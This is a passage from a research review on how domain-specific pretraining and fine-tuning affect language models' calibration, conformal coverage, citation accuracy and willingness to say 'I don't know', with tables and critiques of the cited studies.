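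This is evidence of discrimination, although Luo and colleagues call it calibration. A difference in perplexity is not a probability, so it cannot be too high or too low compared with an accuracy of 63%. The study also reports no confidence results for a general GPT-2, so it doesn't show that narrow training produced a better signal than broad training would have. Luo and colleagues planned to test whether adding text from a neighbouring field, such as psychology, would change performance. That test would vary breadth more directly.

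Older legal models provide some evidence about intermediate breadth. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compared five small models that classified outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. It measured how well each model's confidence separated right classifications from wrong ones, so that doubtful cases could be left to a person. BERT, pretrained on general text, did worst. Among the legal models of the same size, the best had no text from that court in its pretraining data, and the worst had the largest share.

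Santosh and colleagues recommend pretraining on varied legal text, because too much material from the target court may teach a model misleading patterns. They used existing models that also differed in other ways, so the share of court text may not explain their results.

Legal pretraining had no consistent effect on ECE. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) reports an ECE of 0.211 for BERT and 0.238 for LegalBERT on cases from the same court. This gap is smaller than the variation between BERT's training runs. After temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one fitted constant, ECE was 0.032 for BERT and 0.030 for LegalBERT.

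*Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation* (2022) found that LEGAL-BERT was better calibrated than an ordinary fine-tuned model on questions from a legal site (0.165 against 0.243), but much worse calibrated on laypeople's questions from Reddit (0.454 against 0.158). Training on formal legal writing may not help much with the way ordinary people describe their problems.

### Fine-tuning on science questions

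A model can become more confident and better calibrated at the same time. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the general model Qwen3-8B on a set of science questions and asked it to state its confidence. Its average confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2%, but its accuracy rose more, from 31.0% to 49.1%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) therefore fell from 0.587 to 0.486, though it was still badly overconfident.

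The model's average confidence also rose, from 97.1% to 99.6%, when the researchers used the same method to train it to use software tools. In this method, a copy of the model acts as the teacher and is given a worked solution, while the model being trained is given only the question. The model learns to imitate the teacher's certainty along with its answers, although it will not have the solution when someone uses it.

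Zhang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's confidence with the share of the model's own attempts that were right. With a related method that learns from feedback, this lowered average confidence on the science questions from 93.5% to 77.0%. Accuracy stayed near 80%, so the model went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

### Fine-tuning on legal questions

In one matched comparison in law, calibration improved greatly, but the model gave more wrong answers where it should have abstained. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case. The models had to choose which of five candidates described what the earlier case had decided, or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right candidate with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct.

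Demir fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 such questions. One learned from the right answers, and the other learned to match the probabilities of Jev, a model whose developer trained it to return a calibrated probability for each option.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | Picked a candidate when none was right | Answered "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 43.6% | 0.504 | 21.8% | 58.1% |
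| Trained on right answers | 74.9% | 0.023 | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 0.025 | 31.2% | 24.6% |

The original model looks cautious only because it answered "none" to most questions. Training on right answers removed about 1,855 needless abstentions and added about 270 wrong picks. It also made the model's probability of "none" much better at identifying questions with no right candidate (AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.889). A law firm that wanted fewer wrong picks could have the model abstain at a lower probability of "none".

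The version trained on Jev's probabilities was almost as well calibrated but abstained more, so the training target affected how cautious the model became. Demir trained both versions on the same kind of question as the test, including the "none" option. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning on a legal task can greatly improve calibration on that task, but not that training on more legal text would do the same. Demir also trained each version only once.

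Fine-tuning can reduce invented citations too, if the citations in the training examples have been checked. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) tested models on 1,988 questions about Chinese law, counting a cited statute as correct only if its name, number and content were all right. The researchers used GPT-4-turbo to write training answers, then corrected its citations against a database of real statutes. After the models were fine-tuned on these answers, the share of correct statutes rose from 7.5% to 24.2% for Qwen2-7B and from 6.5% to 26.9% for GLM4-9B.

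These gains contrast with the fall in citation validity in every SciFactCheck pair, plausibly because the training data here included checked citations. Further training, which contrasted good answers with the model's own faulty ones, raised GLM4-9B's share to 38.4%, but more than 60% of the statutes it cited still contained errors. The study did not measure whether the model could decline to cite a statute it did not know.

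## Does training on one field upset confidence in other fields?

Fine-tuning a model on one task or field often makes its confidence less reliable on others, even where its accuracy hardly changes. Developers can correct much of this by recalibrating the model, but only in fields for which they have questions with known answers. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

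Earlier work had found that pretraining makes a fine-tuned model better calibrated. Mohta and Raffel (2021), in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, showed that this benefit shrinks when the fine-tuning task comes from a different domain than the pretraining. Later studies measured confidence on tasks outside the new training as well as in the new field itself.

### How conformal coverage works

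The most detailed of these studies measures conformal coverage, which depends on a threshold set in advance. Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer four-option questions with sets of answers that contain the right one at least 80% of the time. The hospital takes nine questions with known answers and records the probability that the model gives to each right answer. From highest to lowest, these probabilities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.

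With n questions and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the value in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.30. For each new question, the hospital keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.55, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.03, the set is A and B.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It is therefore in the top eight, and so inside the set, 80% of the time. This guarantee holds on average over many questions, even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets.

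Now suppose the hospital fine-tunes the model on another subject, and the probabilities for the same question become 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. Under the old threshold, the set contains only A. If the right answer is B, the set no longer includes it. The model's first choice is still A, so its accuracy is the same, but its coverage has fallen.

### Coverage fell further than accuracy

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, looked for this effect in five models from the Pythia, Llama-3 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned each model on eight sequences of tasks. One went from general reading questions to questions about court decisions, and another from the same general questions to medical exam questions. Others moved through standard language tests, increasingly difficult exam questions or different news topics. The researchers set thresholds for 90% coverage, kept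 them fixed as training continued, and measured coverage and accuracy again after each task.

Coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4 across the seven sequences with fixed answer options. Shihab and colleagues report an average ratio of 3.4 between the two losses, although dividing the average losses gives 3.8. The table shows the losses in percentage points at the end of the legal and medical sequences, and the average coverage loss over all seven.

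| Model | Law: coverage | Law: accuracy | Medicine: coverage | Medicine: accuracy | All seven: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 9 | 19 | 6 | 20.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 19 | 7 | 16 | 4 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3 1B | 21 | 6 | 18 | 5 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 27 | 4 | 22 | 3 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 25 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 22.1 |

Training on a specialist field lowered coverage about as much as training on increasingly difficult exam questions. Averaged over the five models, coverage fell by 23 points in the legal sequence, 19 in the medical sequence and 19 in the exam sequence. Further training of almost any kind seems to make the old thresholds less reliable.

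One of the sharpest falls in coverage came when Llama-3 8B was trained on a series of standard language tasks. Over five tasks, the share of its prediction sets that contained the right answer fell from 92% to 61%, while its accuracy stayed within three points of where it began.

Pythia-1.4B had the largest drop in coverage after a single training step. When the researchers trained it to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, its coverage fell from 0.87 to 0.34 on an unrelated task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on that task changed by only two points, but it started at 30%, about the level of random guessing among three options, so it had little room to fall.

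That figure also comes from a single run, and the loss did not last. Coverage on the task rose to 0.70 after the next training step and was 1.00 at the end of the sequence, after the model had trained on the task itself. Coverage of 1.00 overshoots the 0.90 target, which means the sets are larger than they need to be. The old threshold could be too strict after one step and too lenient after another.

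### What changes when coverage falls

For the same Pythia-1.4B sequence, Shihab and colleagues checked what best predicted the change in coverage on each task after each training step. The change in accuracy explained 18% of the variance, while the shift in the model's scores explained 89%. A score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. The researchers measured the shift as the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores before and after training.

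Part of the 89% follows from the definitions, because coverage at a fixed threshold is one point on the cumulative distribution and can't change by more than the largest gap between the two curves. The 18% is more informative, because it suggests that forgotten answers are not the main cause of lost coverage. But the model was close to guessing on several of these tasks, which limits how much its accuracy could have explained.

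Shihab and colleagues also proved a bound that separates two causes of lost coverage:

$$(1-\alpha) - \text{coverage} \;\le\; M L\, d(\theta_1,\theta_k) + \mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_k)$$

In the first term, d is how far training has moved the model's parameters, L is how strongly the scores respond to that movement, and M is how densely the scores can cluster around the threshold. The second term measures how much the questions have changed. In these experiments, the test questions for each task came from the same source throughout, so the second term is zero and the loss comes from the change in the model.

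The largest model, Llama-3 8B, lost the most coverage on average, though it lost the least accuracy. Shihab and colleagues attribute this to larger models' tendency to put nearly all their probability on one option. Because the scores are logarithmic, cutting the second option's probability from 1% to 0.1% changes its score as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%. Neither cut affects which option comes first, but if the second option is the right answer, either could push it past the threshold.

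The evidence for this explanation is indirect, and model size did not have a consistent effect. The smallest model, Pythia-410M, lost more coverage than either of the next two larger models.

### Refitting the threshold

The proposed remedy, calibration replay, is to keep 200 questions with known answers for each task and never train on them. After every update, the developer runs the new model on these questions and calculates a new threshold for each task. This cut the average coverage loss from 20.6 points to about 1.5 without changing the model's answers.

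The table compares calibration replay with alternatives for Llama-3 8B on the hardest sequence, which mixed several kinds of change.

| What the developer does | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old thresholds | 33.1 |
| Keeps the old thresholds but mixes 5% of earlier examples into training | 22.8 |
| Fits one threshold on the latest task | 12.8 |
| Rescales the probabilities for each task | 11.4 |
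| Fits one threshold on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| Fits one threshold per task on 200 questions | 1.8 |
| Fits one threshold per task on 1,000 new questions | 1.1 |

Mixing earlier examples into training reduced the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7 but left most of the coverage loss. The other nine methods for preserving accuracy that Shihab and colleagues tried also left most of the coverage loss, and none brought it below 22 points. A developer who checks only whether a model still answers old questions correctly could therefore miss the damage to its confidence.

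A shared threshold works less well because it guarantees coverage only on average, so high coverage on one task can offset low coverage on another, much as with the single confidence cut-off for LLaMA-65B. Sample size also matters. With 50 questions per task instead of 200, the remaining loss was 4.8 points.

### Is an outdated threshold the whole problem?

If changing one number per task restores coverage, the fault may lie more in the threshold than in the model. Shihab and colleagues attribute the problem to stale thresholds rather than an irreparable loss of capability.

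*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) describes a similar case in classifiers. After fine-tuning on only some of their categories, the classifiers assigned most examples of the missing categories to the fine-tuned ones. Adding a constant to the missing categories' scores restored much of the lost accuracy. The classifiers could still tell the missing categories apart, but the scores for those categories were no longer on the same scale as the scores for the fine-tuned ones.

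Reusing a threshold is not always harmful. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, proved that the coverage lost by doing so cannot exceed a limit set by the errors of the old and new models. When they reused a threshold from one small artificial model on others trained for the same task, average coverage stayed within 0.03 of the 0.90 target. But a specialised model is usually trained for a different task from the original model.

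The problem may also go beyond the threshold. Refitting the threshold restores coverage for any model, even one with random probabilities. On four-option questions, such a model would reach 90% coverage by returning an average of 3.6 options, which would be useless. Restored coverage therefore doesn't show that the model can still separate likely answers from unlikely ones. The average number of options returned before and after training would help show whether it can, but Shihab and colleagues don't report it.

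ECE, which doesn't depend on a conformal threshold, rose sharply at some steps of the Pythia-1.4B run, most of all on the task with three possible answers. The probabilities themselves had therefore become less reliable at those steps.

An outdated threshold can do as much harm as a damaged model. A hospital might send every answer below 80% confidence to a doctor, and an update could make that rule unreliable even if the model's accuracy stayed the same. To correct the threshold, the hospital would need questions with known answers from every field in which it uses the model, including those the new training did not cover. The guarantee also applies only to questions with a fixed list of answers. Shihab and colleagues got similar results with a rough equivalent for writing computer code, but their theorem does not cover it.

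### Stated confidence after learning new facts

Conformal coverage depends on probabilities that ordinary users never see. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead measured the confidence that a model states in its answer. They trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and its accuracy on questions about those authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The Brier score of that confidence was 0.147 worse than before the training, on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

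A Brier score also gets worse when a model makes more mistakes, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points. At confidence c, a wrong answer scores c² and a right one scores (1 − c)², a difference of 2c − 1. If the model had always stated 90% confidence, before and after training, the additional mistakes alone would have worsened the score by 0.8 × 13.9, or about 11 points. The model may therefore mainly have made more mistakes without lowering its confidence to match, rather than become much more confident.

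Prashant and colleagues tried to limit the damage by changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Their method, FINCH, rests on a bound on how much one step can raise the model's loss on old tasks. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the right answers, so it is higher when the model predicts them badly:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \;\le\; C_1\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}} + C_2\,\eta^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

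Here η is the learning rate, L_new is the loss on the current batch of new examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The proof has three steps. The rise in the old loss can't exceed the largest change in the log-probability of any old answer. That change is limited by the learning rate times the size of the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the update. The size of the gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the new loss.

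With a fixed learning rate, the bound is loosest early in training, when the model predicts the new material badly. FINCH makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the loss:

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}}}$$

where κ is a constant that the developer chooses. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1, which keeps the first term of the bound the same at every step. In practice, Prashant and colleagues average the loss over recent batches and cap the learning rate. Unlike methods that give less weight to difficult examples, FINCH still lets the model learn from them.

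They compared FINCH with ordinary fine-tuning on the invented biographies, university-level chemistry questions, and instructions in Galician, which is rare in training data. The table shows the changes on TruthfulQA, in points. For the Brier score, a positive change means the model got worse.

| Trained on | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: FINCH | Brier score: ordinary | Brier score: FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
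| Invented biographies | −13.9 | −2.6 | +14.7 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry | −5.9 | +0.2 | +1.4 | +2.6 |
| Galician | −7.8 | −4.0 | +6.2 | +3.3 |

With FINCH, the model learned the biographies almost as well (83.3%) and kept nearly all its accuracy on TruthfulQA, but its Brier score got 9.1 points worse. If the model had always stated 90% confidence, the additional mistakes would explain only about 2 of those points. The stated confidence itself seems to have become less reliable, and the evidence for this is clearer here than in the ordinary result.

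FINCH also preserved the model's average score on four general tests, which ordinary fine-tuning lowered by 9.6 points. As in the experiments by Shihab and colleagues, preserving accuracy did not preserve calibration. The bound applies to the probabilities a model gives to old answers and doesn't cover the percentages the model states.

Ordinary training on chemistry, the only established specialist field of the three, did little harm to the Brier score, and FINCH made the result slightly worse. The damage therefore varies greatly with the training material. The biographies did the most harm, possibly because they consisted entirely of facts that the model could not have known.

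### Does a wider mixture of training data help?

Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, fine-tuned two general models on different mixtures of data to choose among listed options, as Jev does. They then measured ECE on JevBench, a set of 231 questions outside the training data. With the narrowest mixture, the models learned only to recognise what a person making a request wants, for example so that a bank can direct a customer's question. Broader mixtures added reasoning problems and then long documents.

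| Fine-tuning data | Training steps | ECE, Qwen3.5-4B | ECE, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.057 | 0.278 |
| Requests only | 2,984 | 0.134 | 0.204 |
| Requests and reasoning | 938 | 0.094 | 0.088 |
| Requests, reasoning and long documents | 375 | 0.070 | 0.118 |

In the larger model, the narrowest training more than doubled ECE, and each wider mixture did less harm. Training only on requests also biased this model toward answering "yes", and its accuracy on JevBench fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. The smaller model started out badly calibrated, and every mixture improved its calibration, so narrow training does not always worsen calibration outside its task.

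These results fit the idea that breadth protects calibration, but the wider mixtures also had far fewer training steps, which alone could explain why they did less harm. Training on each mixture for the same number of steps would separate the two explanations. Li and Wagle also chose some of the additional data after studying errors on JevBench, which may have favoured the wider mixtures on that test.

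Li and Wagle found a way to avoid the damage in the larger model. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, and they penalised changes to the starting model's probabilities that the new task did not require. ECE was 0.057 before training and 0.050 after, a difference too small to count as an improvement on 231 questions. LoRA without such a penalty gave no protection in the biography experiment by Prashant and colleagues, where the Brier score worsened by 14.9 points.

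Broad fine-tuning can harm calibration too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7%, but ECE rose by 13.1%. Putting questions in chat format added another 2.7%. Part of a specialised model's overconfidence may therefore come from the same kind of instruction tuning that general assistants receive.

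The training method also matters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the original, one further trained only by imitating example answers, and one that had also gone through preference training, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in a pair. The first two were better calibrated than the third. The paper attributes this to the loss used in each kind of training. Imitation training uses a proper loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, and the preference training does not. But a proper loss rewards accurate probabilities only on the training material, which may be why the imitation training used by Shihab and colleagues could still upset confidence on other tasks.

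Many fine-tuning studies would not detect damage to a model's confidence in other fields. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to classify financial headlines. Its calibration on headlines improved, and it scored close to the starting model on tests of general knowledge, science and instruction following. Those general tests measured only whether the model answered correctly or followed instructions, so its confidence outside finance could have changed without affecting the scores.

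Fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence more accurate outside the training data when the training targets accurate confidence. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose commercial model, to state its confidence on exam questions, school mathematics and trivia. Both calibration and discrimination improved on TruthfulQA and on medical and legal questions, none of which were used in training, with almost no change in accuracy.

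## Why do fine-tuned models stop saying "I don't know"?

Fine-tuning can completely stop a model from admitting ignorance, even on questions unrelated to the new training data. The model may have lost its knowledge of its own limits, or only the ability to express that knowledge. More evidence supports the second explanation, but much of it is indirect, and the two explanations may partly describe the same change.

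### From abstaining to always answering

In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first checked that two general models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, abstained on questions they could not answer. They then fine-tuned each model on one of three sets of new facts: invented business contracts, biographies of invented authors, or news from the first half of 2025, after the models' original training data ended.

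Afterwards, the researchers asked 187 questions about things that do not exist, such as the lifespan of a mythical creature from "RYFUNOP". Human judges counted a response as an abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and showed that the model had understood the question. The table gives the percentage of responses that were abstentions. "Replay" means mixing unanswerable questions into the training as examples of when to abstain, and SEAT is the researchers' own method.

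| Training method | Llama: contracts | Llama: authors | Llama: news | Qwen: contracts | Qwen: authors | Qwen: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA | 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 4.7 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Replay | 80.6 | 48.7 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| SEAT | 95.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 99.4 | 100 |

Shen and colleagues also asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model's training data ended before he died. Before fine-tuning, Llama replied that it was not aware of any such announcement and asked for more context. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy," and the LoRA version answered, "Ringo Starr's."

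This is an extreme case, because Shen and colleagues trained the models until they could reproduce the new answers almost word for word. The contract set has only 400 questions, so it is easy to memorise. Ordinary specialisation can have a much milder effect. For instance, most of the science models in SciFactCheck became more likely to abstain when asked for references.

The results also suggest that a narrow subject does not cause the loss of abstention, since training on news events reduced abstention to zero just as training on contracts did. In all three training sets, every question comes with a definite answer.

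### A shift in internal activity

Shen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning disturbs the model's internal separation between known and unknown questions. As a model reads a question, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and the model uses the last layer's activations to choose its next token. The researchers plotted those activations on a few fixed axes, chosen to show the main variation among the 187 unanswerable questions.

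Before fine-tuning, well-known facts and invented ones formed separate groups on the plot. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, the groups overlapped, and even questions about invented authors, which the model had never seen, lay among the known facts. Shen and colleagues infer that this shift leads the model to treat unanswerable questions as answerable.

They support this with a bound on how much abstention can change:

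$$|A(\theta)-A(\theta_0)| \;\le\; L\,\|W\|\;\mathbb{E}\,\|h_{\theta}(Q)-h_{\theta_0}(Q)\|$$

Here A is the model's average tendency to abstain on unanswerable questions Q, and θ₀ and θ are its parameters before and after fine-tuning. The last layer's activations are h, the matrix W turns them into token scores, and L limits how fast the tendency to abstain can change with those scores. Fine-tuning therefore cannot reduce abstention much unless it changes the activations substantially.

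The converse does not follow, because activations can move while those for known and unknown questions stay distinct. If fine-tuning moved every activation by the same amount in the same direction, the two groups would remain as far apart as before, but the model might now answer every question. The bound is therefore compatible with both explanations.

### Freezing parameters and altering names

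SEAT uses two measures to preserve a model's ability to say "I don't know." The first, sparse updating, freezes a random 80% of the model's parameters and trains the rest. This limits how far activations move on unrelated questions while leaving enough parameters free to learn the new facts.

The other measure is a penalty that uses altered names. For each training example, the researchers make a copy with a randomly invented name in place of the real subject. They then penalise the model if its response to the copy differs from the starting model's response:

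$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new facts}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{start}}(y\mid\tilde{x})\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(y\mid\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual training loss, x̃ is the copy with the altered name, and KL measures how much the two models' probabilities for a response y differ. The researchers set γ, the weight of the penalty, to 1. Suppose the model is learning the delivery address in one contract. The copy is a question about the address in a contract between companies the model has never seen, and the starting model would abstain on it. The penalty trains the new model to keep abstaining.

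Llama trained on the contracts abstained 0% of the time with neither measure, 63.0% with the penalty alone, 80.6% with sparse updating alone, and 95.4% with both. With sparse updating alone, the model could still fail on questions that resembled the training data. When asked about the warranty in an unfamiliar contract, it invented a two-year period, while the model trained with both measures abstained. Models trained with SEAT still answered 99.1% of questions about well-known facts correctly, so SEAT did not make them refuse everything.

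However, the penalty trains the model on invented names, and the test questions are also about invented things, so SEAT's high scores may overstate how well it protects abstention on obscure facts about real people and places. The SEAT version of Llama did abstain on the question about Kevin Farrell, but one example is too little evidence to rule this out.

Independent evidence supports penalising changes in a model's output during fine-tuning. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training on new facts lowered accuracy on facts the model already knew by about 15 percentage points. A penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier version reduced this drop to about 2 points, while penalties on parameter changes helped much less.

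Kaplan and colleagues also found that new names interfere with similar old ones. Learning 10,000 facts about invented places with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", lowered accuracy on real places by 10.3 points. With random identifiers instead of names, the drop was only 2.1 points. This supports SEAT's concern about similar names, but it does not fully explain the loss of abstention. The company names in the contracts are random letters, such as "Wnzatj", which should hardly interfere with a question about Kevin Farrell. The model may also have learned to answer every question.

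### Evidence that knowledge of limits survives

Shi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning impairs a model's ability to express what it doesn't know. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of general factual questions, and tested it on FalseQA, which includes questions based on false assumptions. They then trained probes on the model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

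The probes did this well at every layer of the fine-tuned model. Probes trained on the starting model also worked on the fine-tuned one without retraining. This is stronger evidence because it suggests that the original signal survived, whereas a newly trained probe could be detecting some other difference.

The model also regained much of its lost honesty score after only 60 training steps on examples of when to say "I don't know". Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could still detect its limits and only needed retraining to express them.

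Their honesty score is the F1 score for refusals, which can rise simply because a model refuses more often. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question has an F1 of 67%. The refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, is a better measure of whether a model refuses the right questions, and it would be zero for that model.

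The table gives averages over five honesty tests for two fine-tuned versions of Llama, one trained on HotpotQA and the other on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. F1 is a percentage and the gap is in percentage points.

| Treatment after fine-tuning | HotpotQA: F1 | HotpotQA: gap | MedMCQA: F1 | MedMCQA: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.1 | 57.2 | 34.6 |
| Retraining on "I don't know" examples | 70.6 | 33.4 | 67.0 | 23.7 |
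| Restoring random neurons, with compensation | 65.4 | 36.3 | 67.4 | 40.4 |
| Restoring selected neurons, with compensation | 72.8 | 42.6 | 73.0 | 46.2 |

Retraining raised the HotpotQA model's F1 by almost 19 points but its refusal gap by only 2. In the medical model, F1 rose by 10 points while the gap shrank by 11. So much of the recovery in F1 came from refusing more questions of every kind. A model could learn to do that in 60 steps whether or not it could still identify questions it couldn't answer, so the fast recovery is weak evidence that this ability survived fine-tuning.

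Prompting did not restore appropriate abstention either. When Shi and colleagues added examples of suitable abstentions to the prompt, average F1 fell from 52.0% to 25.6% for the HotpotQA model and from 57.2% to 49.1% for the medical model. They suggest that instruction tuning had weakened the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

### Restoring selected neurons

Shi and colleagues also tried to repair the fine-tuned models directly, by returning some neurons to their original values. A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix. The method needs only 128 examples that test honesty and 128 from the new task. For each neuron, it estimates how strongly changes to its weights affect performance on each set, and calculates a priority:

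$$r = s_{\text{honesty}}\,\log\frac{s_{\text{honesty}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

where each s is the neuron's estimated importance for that set. The priority is highest for neurons that matter a lot for honesty and little for the task. The method selects the top half of the neurons in each layer, then keeps only those in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed them most. It restores these neurons, about 20% of the model's parameters, to their values before fine-tuning.

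The restored neurons no longer fit well with the rest of the fine-tuned model. A compensation step therefore adjusts them so that each layer's output on the honesty examples is again close to the starting model's.

With both steps, the refusal gap grew by about 12 points in each model, and accuracy on the new task hardly changed. This is better evidence for lost expression than the fast retraining, because the models became more selective as well as more cautious. But the restored neurons came from the starting model, so they could have brought back lost knowledge too.

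Shi and colleagues report that the method recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty, but their main results don't include the starting model's scores, which are needed to check this. In the table above, average F1 over the two models rises from 54.6% to 72.9%, an increase of about a third. The 33.25% may therefore be the improvement relative to the fine-tuned models' scores, not the share of lost honesty recovered.

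The improvement was also uneven. On FalseQA, the HotpotQA model's refusal gap shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 points after the repair. If that test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the published scores imply that the model refused about 71% of the answerable ones after the repair, up from about 26% before.

The choice of neurons mattered less than the name "honesty-critical neurons restoration" suggests. Restoring the same number of random neurons, with compensation, produced about two-thirds of the method's gain in F1 and about half of its gain in the refusal gap. So the results do not show that honesty depends on a small, identifiable set of neurons.

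The medical model is a poor test of specialisation. It got only about 10% of the MedMCQA questions right, while random guessing among the four options would get 25%. The researchers may have left out the options, or the model may have answered in a format that the scoring did not recognise. In either case, the result is weak evidence about a competent medical model.

### What the probes may be detecting

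A successful probe does not prove that a model recognises its limits, because the wording of a question may reveal whether it is answerable. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained probes on five general models using SelfAware, one of the five tests in Shi and colleagues' comparison. The probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier given only the text of the questions reached 0.87.

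Fine-tuning does not change the words of a question, so a probe that relies on wording could work just as well if fine-tuning had erased the model's information about its limits.

Wagner then used real questions from an online forum, some of which rested on false assumptions. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the words alone. So the models' activations contain some information about answerability beyond the wording, but much less than the first test suggested. Detecting a false assumption is also different from recognising that one has never learned a fact, and the signal barely distinguished questions a model answered correctly from those it got wrong.

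Fine-tuning can make probe results misleading in other ways. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) trained pairs of models on correct or incorrect answers. Probes distinguished the two almost perfectly, but on reworded questions their AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance. Probes could also distinguish two models fine-tuned on random, unrelated data. Some of the movement in Shen and colleagues' plots may therefore be a general effect of fine-tuning, unrelated to abstention.

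### How a signal can exist without being expressed

Other experiments make it more plausible that fine-tuned models still distinguish questions they can't answer but stop expressing uncertainty, although they don't test whether fine-tuning on new facts causes this. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten general models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It compared each model's scores for two tokens on each question: the likeliest one to begin an answer and the likeliest one to begin an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the answer token still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

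Nguyen and colleagues traced whether a model answers or abstains to a small share of its components. Those in earlier layers made answering more likely, while those in later layers made abstaining more likely, but often not by enough to change the outcome. Fine-tuning only on answerable questions might strengthen the first group or weaken the second, and the model would then stop abstaining even if it still detected unanswerable questions.

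The effect may differ between model families. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and abstains only when something triggers it. Earlier work found that Gemma 2 does the reverse, abstaining by default unless it recognises a name.

Fine-tuning can also make stored facts harder to retrieve without erasing them. In *MoRFI* (2026), Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B on facts it did not know and another on facts it already knew. The first version's accuracy on test questions was 17.8%, and the second's was 33.3%. Adjusting a single internal feature raised the first version's accuracy to 23.8%, and most of the recovered answers were ones the second version also got right. This shows that some lost facts were still stored, but not whether the model's knowledge of its own limits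 survives in the same way.

### Can both explanations be right?

The plots and the probe results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a model's activations had only two coordinates. Before fine-tuning, known questions lie at (2, 1) and unknown ones at (−2, −1). Fine-tuning moves the unknown ones to (2, −1) and leaves the known ones in place. A plot of the first coordinate then shows one group instead of two, but a newly trained probe can still separate known from unknown questions perfectly using the second coordinate.

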